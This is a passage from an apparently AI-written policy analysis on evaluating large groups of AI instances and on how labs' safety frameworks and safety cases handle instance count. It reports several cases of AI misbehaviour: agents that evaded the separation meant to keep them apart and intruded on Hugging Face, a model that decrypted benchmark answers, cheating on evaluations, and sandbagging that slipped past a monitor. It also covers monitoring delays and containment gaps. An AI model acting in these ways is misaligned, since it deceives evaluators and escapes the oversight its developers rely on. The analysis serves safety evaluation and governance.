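The pilot method in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is more careful. It fits two numbers, c and β, to the pilot's results. The number of members that contribute independent evidence keeps growing with the group if β is positive, but soon reaches a ceiling if β is close to zero. This helps predict how well a group will answer questions, but a pilot with few instances can't reveal behaviour that starts only in larger groups.

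A threshold in the task can cause a sudden change. Suppose a job would take one instance 900 hours, divides perfectly and has a deadline of 24 hours. It needs at least 38 instances. Groups of 1 and 10 would always fail, so a curve fitted to those sizes would predict failure at every size, but a group of 100 would always succeed.

Groups can also perform worse once they pass a certain size. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes a study in which groups above a size limit could no longer reach a consensus. The limit was generally higher for more capable models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached a consensus with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

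Tests of small groups also miss roles that appear in larger ones, such as the integrators in Agensh's largest group. A group of eight has little use for a full-time integrator, so its results don't show how well one would work.

A tester can check a curve by predicting the largest group's score before testing that group. If the prediction is close, extending the curve to groups two or three times larger seems reasonable for planning, with a margin at least as wide as the prediction error. I would not use an extrapolated curve to claim that a population can't do something dangerous.

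### What the test costs

Suppose a tester runs groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instances on one task, giving each instance 10 million tokens at an assumed price of $2 per million.

| Instances | Total tokens | Cost of one run | Cost of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | $20 | $100 |
| 10 | 100 million | $200 | $1,000 |
| 100 | 1 billion | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 billion | $20,000 | $100,000 |
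| All sizes | 11.1 billion | $22,220 | $111,100 |

The largest group accounts for 90 percent of the cost. Five runs of each smaller size would cost only $11,100, but the tester would have to extrapolate tenfold to the largest size. Running twenty tasks at all four sizes would cost about $2.2 million.

The run with one instance already provides the same-hours baseline. A baseline pool of 1,000 independent instances costs another $20,000, and the tester can draw random sets of 10 or 100 from it to compare with the smaller groups.

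The hardest baseline to run is a single instance that uses as many tokens as the whole group. An instance that reads and writes a combined 1,000 tokens per second would need about 28 hours to match the total for a group of ten, and 116 days for a group of 1,000. For large groups, testers may have to omit this baseline and say so.

Someone also has to examine the 1,111 transcripts that a single set of runs produces. METR's investigators had to rely on AI agents to read about that many after the Hugging Face intrusion.

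### Cheaper substitutes

Small tests can measure some of the skills a population needs. Mediratta and colleagues' pairs of conflicting programming requests test whether two instances can produce changes that work together. A similar test of delegation could give an orchestrator one job that should be split and one that shouldn't, then check whether it splits only the first and gives its subagents enough information. Such tests are small enough that developers could run them on every new model.

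A single instance's score can help choose which tasks to test with many instances. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* draws on the 260 configurations in Kim and colleagues' study. It reports that a threshold based on this score correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94 percent of validation cases on two coding benchmarks. But the threshold would have been wrong about the DeLM experiments on long command-line tasks, so a high score isn't a good reason to skip the group test.

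Simulation is practical even for very large groups. A study of word choices in the naming game covered groups of up to a million agents, according to City St George's, a London university. But that game has a limited number of possible situations, while nobody can list every situation an agent might face when breaking into a network.

These substitutes miss what happens when many instances work in the same place. Two instances won't overload a shared server or develop a system of integrators, and they are unlikely to make a discovery that happens once in a thousand tries. A model that does badly on small tests of delegation and merging may still do well on work that needs little of either, such as searching separate programs for flaws. Good results on small tests are a reason to run a large one, but a large test may still be needed after bad results.

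### Keeping the results valid

Independent instances are a useful baseline only if they have no contact with each other. In the Hugging Face incident, an unplanned test of a population, OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, according to METR (2026), but they found a way to communicate. If the instances in a baseline did the same, cooperation could appear to add nothing. Each run therefore needs its own accounts, repositories and storage. To detect contact between runs, a tester can also plant a different harmless phrase in each one and search for it in the others.

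Instances with internet access may find the answers to the test. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (ypyl, 2026), a summary of an Anthropic report, gives the rate of unintended solutions as 0.87 percent for groups and 0.24 percent for single agents. In one case, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, using 38 times the median number of tokens. Groups may find more such shortcuts simply because they search more. In later BrowseComp tests, Anthropic scanned the transcripts for leaked answers and counted the affected questions as wrong.

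Cheating can distort results even when only one instance is tested. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours. In a group, a way to cheat can spread from one instance to many, so testers should keep the final tests hidden and report scores both with and without the suspect results.

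Broken tasks add to the temptation, as they did in ExploitGym. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the experts who built the benchmark suspected a few of its tasks were impossible. Testers can remove many broken tasks by checking that a known solution passes. Anthropic did this with ProgramBench, dropping 34 of 200 tasks because the original program scored below 90 percent on the hidden tests.

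Testers also need to isolate the whole population securely from the outside world. A thousand instances are much more likely than one to find a rare way out, and an instance that gets out may share the method with the others. Instances in a cooperating group need to communicate, so the barrier has to surround all of them and the services they share. Testers also need a way to stop every instance at once.

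*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes OpenAI for patching the immediate flaws and resuming training after discovering its agents' earlier message board. It recommends stronger containment and network controls, and public funding for secure cyber ranges. These measures would matter even more for tests that deliberately encourage instances to work together.

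### What OpenAI's playbook leaves out

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside organizations that test its models explains which harness suits tests of what a model can do, tests of safeguards, and comparisons between models. To measure the most a model can do, it recommends the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget "a capable user would reasonably use". If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the tester should describe it as a lower bound.

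This advice seems right for populations too. A capable user with enough money can run a thousand instances, so the strongest credible setup may well be a group. But the playbook doesn't mention groups, and a tester could follow all its recommendations with a single instance. The table shows what else a population test would need.

| The playbook asks testers to report | A population test should add |
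|---|---|
| The claim and the system tested | The number of instances and whether they share a goal |
| The harness and tools | Communication channels, roles, and which instances can start others |
| Tokens, attempts, time and cost | Totals for the group as well as limits per instance |
| Expected cost per success | The same figure for all three baselines |
| Checks for cheating, leaked answers and broken tasks | Checks for contact between runs and for cheats that spread |

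The playbook also asks testers to run OpenAI's models in Codex at a minimum. Codex can start subagents, so a report should state whether it did. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a score came from one instance or several.

The playbook treats broken tasks as a reason scores may be too low. Two months after its publication, the Hugging Face incident showed that broken tasks can cause far more serious problems.

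The STREAM standard fills some of the gaps in reporting. In it, McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. A developer could treat group size as one of those conditions, but the standard covers how to report a test and doesn't assess the test's quality.

### Groups that developers have tested

Some developers and researchers did test groups in 2026. The table lists the main published tests, including several that earlier sections describe.

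| Published test | Group size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 system card, May | Teams of 3 and 5, or up to 20 subagents with four active at once | Web search and rebuilding programs |
| Claude Opus 5 system card, July | Teams of 5 and 10, or any number of subagents | Web search and rebuilding programs |
| Kimi K2.5 report | Up to 100 subagents | Web search |
| Anthropic's multi-agent research | 45 agents, and groups of 10 to 80 | Finding software flaws, and building games |
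| Agensh | 1 to 1,024 | Rebuilding programs |

The system card for Claude Mythos 5 also includes a group result. R&D World (2026) lists the model's BrowseComp scores as 88.0 percent for a single agent and 93.3 percent for a group.

Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Opus 5 that a team of ten instances scored 93.6 percent on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single instance. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast as a single instance with a limit of 10 million tokens, and the team of ten was only slightly faster, at 5.9 times.

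The fixed teams in these cards had at most ten members, far fewer than the group that formed on the message board at OpenAI had. The cards' multi-agent sections also cover only web search and programming, not cyberattacks or weapons. Among government institutes, AISI has published some of the most demanding cyber tests, but its results on Zero Energy come from instances working alone. METR studied a much larger group, but only after the incident.

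Anthropic came close to running one of the missing baselines. On ProgramBench, it compared a team of five Opus 5 instances with a single instance, limiting each instance to 1 million tokens. In a separate test, a single instance raised its score from 83 to 93 percent over five consecutive sessions of up to 1 million tokens each. This gave it the same total limit as the team, but the two tests used different configurations of the model, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The multi-agent sections of both cards compare groups only with single instances, not with an equal number of independent ones, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from cooperation.

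## How safety frameworks and safety cases treat the number of instances

An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on the most dangerous things its models might do. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards, and describes how the company will test for them. Most tests involve one instance or a small group, so the wording of a threshold affects whether the company must also consider what a thousand instances could do. A company can define a threshold by what a model can do, by what a system built from it can do, or by an outcome such as faster AI progress.

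### Google's models, systems and teams

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, defines its main thresholds as levels of ability at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A thousand instances with a message board are a system in the ordinary sense, so the thresholds seem to cover them. But Google also describes each threshold as the minimum set of abilities a model needs to cause the harm, which focuses on the model rather than the system.

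Google's rules for testing also don't mention groups of instances. Google tries to use suitable scaffolding (another word for a harness) and enough computing power to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. This should include groups, because people already build systems with many instances, but a tester could follow the rule with one well-equipped instance.

Google considers the scope of a deployment only once a model has reached a threshold. It then estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, taking scope into account because a small private release may be much less risky than a public one. If a model hasn't reached any threshold, Google accepts the risk of deploying it because the model "should not possess the capabilities required". So if a single-instance test misses what a group can do, Google may never consider how many instances will run.

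An increase in the number of instances may not lead to new tests. Google reassesses later versions of a model if they have meaningful new abilities. If the same version got cheaper and customers ran a hundred times as many instances, that rule wouldn't require a new assessment, although Google also monitors how people use its models after release.

Google's threshold for automating AI research handles groups better. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. The team's budget therefore determines how many instances can replace it. If ten researchers cost $5 million a year and an instance costs $4 an hour, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same money pays for about 140 instances working around the clock, not counting the cost of experiments. If the price halves, the budget pays for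 twice as many, so a model could cross the threshold without changing.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well.

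Most of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework describe what "the model" can do, but several provisions concern scale. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and OpenAI then requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The framework also covers new agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. These categories should include a new harness that lets thousands of instances share their work. OpenAI aims to test with the best harnesses available and treats the results as a lower bound.

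GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical in any area. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

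The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a test in which Astra could use up to 64 instances as subagents. The company's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections, on a build that turned out to lack some security features. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

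This is the clearest case of a developer using a group test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But OpenAI doesn't report how many subagents Astra used, or how well it did without them. The security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests of Astra. Those tests used different targets and had no public internet access, so the subagents may not explain the difference. Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's results might have placed Astra below Critical.

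OpenAI also considers the number of interactions when it designs safeguards. It assesses cyber risk for whole operations and campaigns, because a user can spread harmless-looking steps across many sessions and accounts. In one refusal test, which applies the formula for repeated attempts to the defender, Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n of an attacker's attempts.

The assessment of AI self-improvement fits its threshold less well. A model is High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This threshold describes the combined effect of all the instances at the company, but OpenAI placed Astra below High using much smaller tasks. These included finding bugs in past experiments, where it scored 78 percent, and speeding up the training of a small model on one GPU.

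None of these tasks measures how much thousands of instances add to the company's research each day. OpenAI's own logs, which record 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, come closer. If each agent-workday were worth a day of a mid-career engineer's time, every researcher would already have the equivalent of three assistants. An agent-workday may be worth much less, but a test on one GPU can't measure how much less.

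The Astra decision also exposed gaps in the framework. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) described the update as still planned. The September system card applied the thresholds of version 2.

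OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion and held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release.

### Thresholds based on the pace of progress

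Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as the latest version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. Because this threshold is defined by an outcome, it applies to all instances together, whether the doubling comes from one brilliant instance or 100,000 ordinary ones, and however they communicate. The company's own research serves as the test, so nobody has to guess the right group size or harness.

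The disadvantage is that a company can measure the pace of progress only afterward. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. METR, which had access to extensive private data, agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

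On November 10, five days after that review, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold for doubled pace. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). If this is the threshold METR had in mind, as seems likely, and METR's suspicion is right, the announcement came almost four months late. Relying on a forecast did shorten the delay, because Anthropic didn't wait for a current model to demonstrate the doubling.

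The day before the filing, Anthropic published a system card judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The pace of a company's research depends on its staff, chips, harnesses and number of instances as well as its latest model.

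The early indicator for OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company must be able to sustain that pace for several months.

Six months at five times the 2024 pace equals two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace, and the acceleration would probably be gradual. In a made-up example where the pace starts at the 2024 level and doubles every six months, it reaches five times that level after 14 months. If OpenAI then waits six months to confirm it, the warning comes after 20 months, when about six and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace has already happened. With a threshold of twice the 2024 pace and the same wait, the warning comes after 12 months and a little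 over two years' worth of progress.

The early indicator doesn't solve this problem because it describes a single agent. A thousand instances, each about as good as an ordinary researcher, might speed up research fivefold without any of them being superhuman. OpenAI would then have to rely on the late indicator, since only that one covers many instances working together.

Both indicators are also hard to measure. OpenAI doesn't specify a test for a superhuman research scientist, a way to decide whether two improvements are equivalent, or how many months count as several. OpenAI itself decides whether a model meets the indicators, and Astra's system card includes outside tests of biology and cybersecurity but none of self-improvement. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce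 the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. OpenAI also judges whether it has met these conditions.

There is a reasonable case for setting the threshold this high. Halting development is costly, and a model may do well on benchmarks for parts of a researcher's job while other steps still limit progress. A measured fivefold acceleration is much harder to dismiss. The High level is also meant to give an earlier warning, and OpenAI requires extra safeguards for models it expects to reach Critical as well as those that already have. OpenAI acted before it was certain about Astra's cyber abilities.

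These arguments support keeping the late indicator as a backstop, but OpenAI still needs an early one that covers groups. Google's team threshold could be a model for it. A tester could give a group of instances a real research project, with the budget of the team that would normally do it, and compare the group's results with the team's. This could show, before the company relies on the group and speeds up, that the group can replace the team.

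### What the law adds

Some governments now require companies to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It sorts cyber risk into three tiers, and its description of the highest tier closely follows the Critical threshold. The examples include coordinated campaigns against several organizations and campaigns that a model directs itself, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many instances a test should use.

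The EU Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes scalability, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems. A company that follows the Code therefore has reason to consider the whole population of instances. But the Code lets each company define its own risk tiers, so a company could define every tier by what one instance can do.

OpenAI also commits to documenting why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. One such condition could be exceeding a maximum number of instances. If OpenAI had tested a group of 65 instances and expected customers to run groups of 10,000, it could state in this document that the test does not support its conclusion for groups that large.

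### Where one instance stands for the whole deployment

Google makes a short version of an inability argument when it accepts a model as incapable of severe harm because it is below every threshold. A 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues sets out a full version for cyberattacks, in four stages. The developer first describes the risks, such as a criminal with little training using the model to shut down a power company. It then chooses proxy tasks for the attack, sets the test conditions, and reports the results.

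When a developer sets the test conditions, one instance comes to represent the whole deployment. The conditions must be at least as favourable to the model as any it will have in use. If one instance fails a task with 10 million tokens, the result supports a claim only about one instance with that budget. A developer who concludes that "the model" can't do the task has extended the result to every group of instances that users might assemble.

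In Clymer and colleagues' 2024 method, a developer divides everything it plans to deploy, called the macrosystem, into subsystems. The developer assesses each subsystem separately, then assesses what they could do together. This second assessment should prevent the developer from treating a deployment as safe just because each instance is harmless on its own.

An inability argument also assumes that the model performed as well as it could in the test. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra underperforming in secret. These results don't show that Astra underperforms without being told to. Testing a large group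 wouldn't solve the problem, because identical instances could all underperform for the same reason.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims in its argument about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. If the first of these were wrong for a group of instances, the others could still partly support the argument. But they would need to hold for the group too, since a safeguard that stops one instance may not stop a thousand.

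### An argument for a stated maximum

A developer can repair the inability argument by stating how large a population it covers. The usual step is:

*One instance failed the proxy tasks, so the deployed model can't do X.*

The rewritten step is:

*Over the next T days, at most N instances will run, with no more than B tokens in total, fixed permissions and only the listed ways to communicate. A group with at least these resources did its best and failed the proxy tasks by a wide margin. The chance that the deployment does X in that time is therefore below ε.*

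The most direct evidence is a test of a group at least as large as the maximum group size. If a developer can show that the instances are separate, it can also use results from single instances. The chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is at most K × p, where p is the highest chance of success for any single attempt. This holds even if instances make the same mistakes, provided that no attempt helps another.

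To keep the total chance of success across K attempts below ε, the chance per attempt, p, must be below ε/K. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 3K/ε test runs with no successes. If ε is 1 percent, ten attempts in deployment require 3,000 test runs, which would cost about $30,000 at the price AISI paid per run on its cyber tasks. This approach is therefore realistic only for very small deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers.

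K is the number of attempts, so limiting how many instances run at once isn't enough. Ten instances that restart every hour make 1,680 attempts in a week. The argument needs several operating limits, with evidence that each one works.

| Operating limit | Why the argument needs it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Instances running at once | More instances can do more before a deadline or before defenders respond | Server records, and failed efforts to start too many |
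| Total tokens and attempts | A single instance can keep retrying | Usage totals that combine linked accounts |
| Separation between groups | Instances can build on each other's findings | Tests in which instances try hard to make contact |
| Accounts and permissions | Each new account or network offers more chances | Regular checks of what instances can reach |
| An expiry date | Better harnesses can make the same model more capable | New group tests before the date |

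Separation is the hardest of these limits to prove. OpenAI tried and failed to keep its agents apart before the Hugging Face intrusion. A developer who can't show that instances will stay apart should assume they can communicate and should test them as one group.

The limits also need a way to stop all the instances quickly. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm or pause the work. In that hour, a thousand instances can do as much work as one instance does in almost six weeks. A safety case should therefore express the delay in instance-hours as well as minutes.

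Monitoring also has to grow with the number of instances. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and people still have to review the most serious alerts. If each instance set off one false alarm every 1,000 hours, 10,000 instances would produce ten an hour. If each alarm took half an hour to resolve, they would keep five review teams continuously busy.

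The rewritten case is partly a control argument if the developer has to enforce the limit on the number of instances. Such a limit is a safeguard, and Goemans and colleagues' version has to hold without safeguards. The case remains a pure inability argument only if the limit comes from something outside the developer's control that nobody can easily change, such as the number of chips an attacker could obtain.

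### Who can break the limits

The developer itself may be the first to exceed the limits, since it has plenty of chips and commercial reasons to use them. The server software should therefore enforce the limits, and anyone who wants to raise them should first have to update the safety case.

Customers can get around per-account limits by opening or stealing other accounts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised accounts and tasks divided into parts. A developer can look for accounts that share payment details, targets or unusual methods, but it can't be sure of linking them all. The stated maximum number of instances should therefore be large enough to cover groups of accounts the developer fails to detect.

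Someone who steals the weights isn't bound by the developer's limits, so the number of instances they can run depends on their chips. With 3,000 suitable GPUs, a thief could run about 100 instances if each needs 30, and more if the same chips can serve several at once. An inability argument that covers theft needs either a maximum number of instances based on what the best-equipped likely thief could run, or strong evidence that nobody will steal the weights.

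Google recommends stronger protection against theft of model weights as models become better at AI research. On a scale from the research organization RAND, it recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for those that can automate a research team. It doesn't recommend level 4 for acceleration partly because it expects the gains to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. That may be true of AI research, which needs data, chips and established procedures. The reasoning applies less well to intrusion, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face set up their own message board and divided the work without a company's workflows.

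Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards, build better harnesses and run as many instances as their hardware allows. The developer can't enforce a token budget, separate the instances or recall the model when the safety case expires. Even if no single user has many chips, a thousand users who each run 100 instances make as many attempts in total as one user who runs 100,000, though they may share less of what they learn.

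Google allows that the benefits of releasing a model's weights may outweigh the risks. A developer should argue for that separately from any claim of inability. To claim inability for an open-weight model, the developer has to show that even the largest group of instances users could plausibly assemble would fail, both now and with the chips and harnesses of later years. Because one instance's failures don't show that many instances would fail, the developer needs evidence of an obstacle that more instances can't remove, such as a physical step that neither the model nor its users could carry out.
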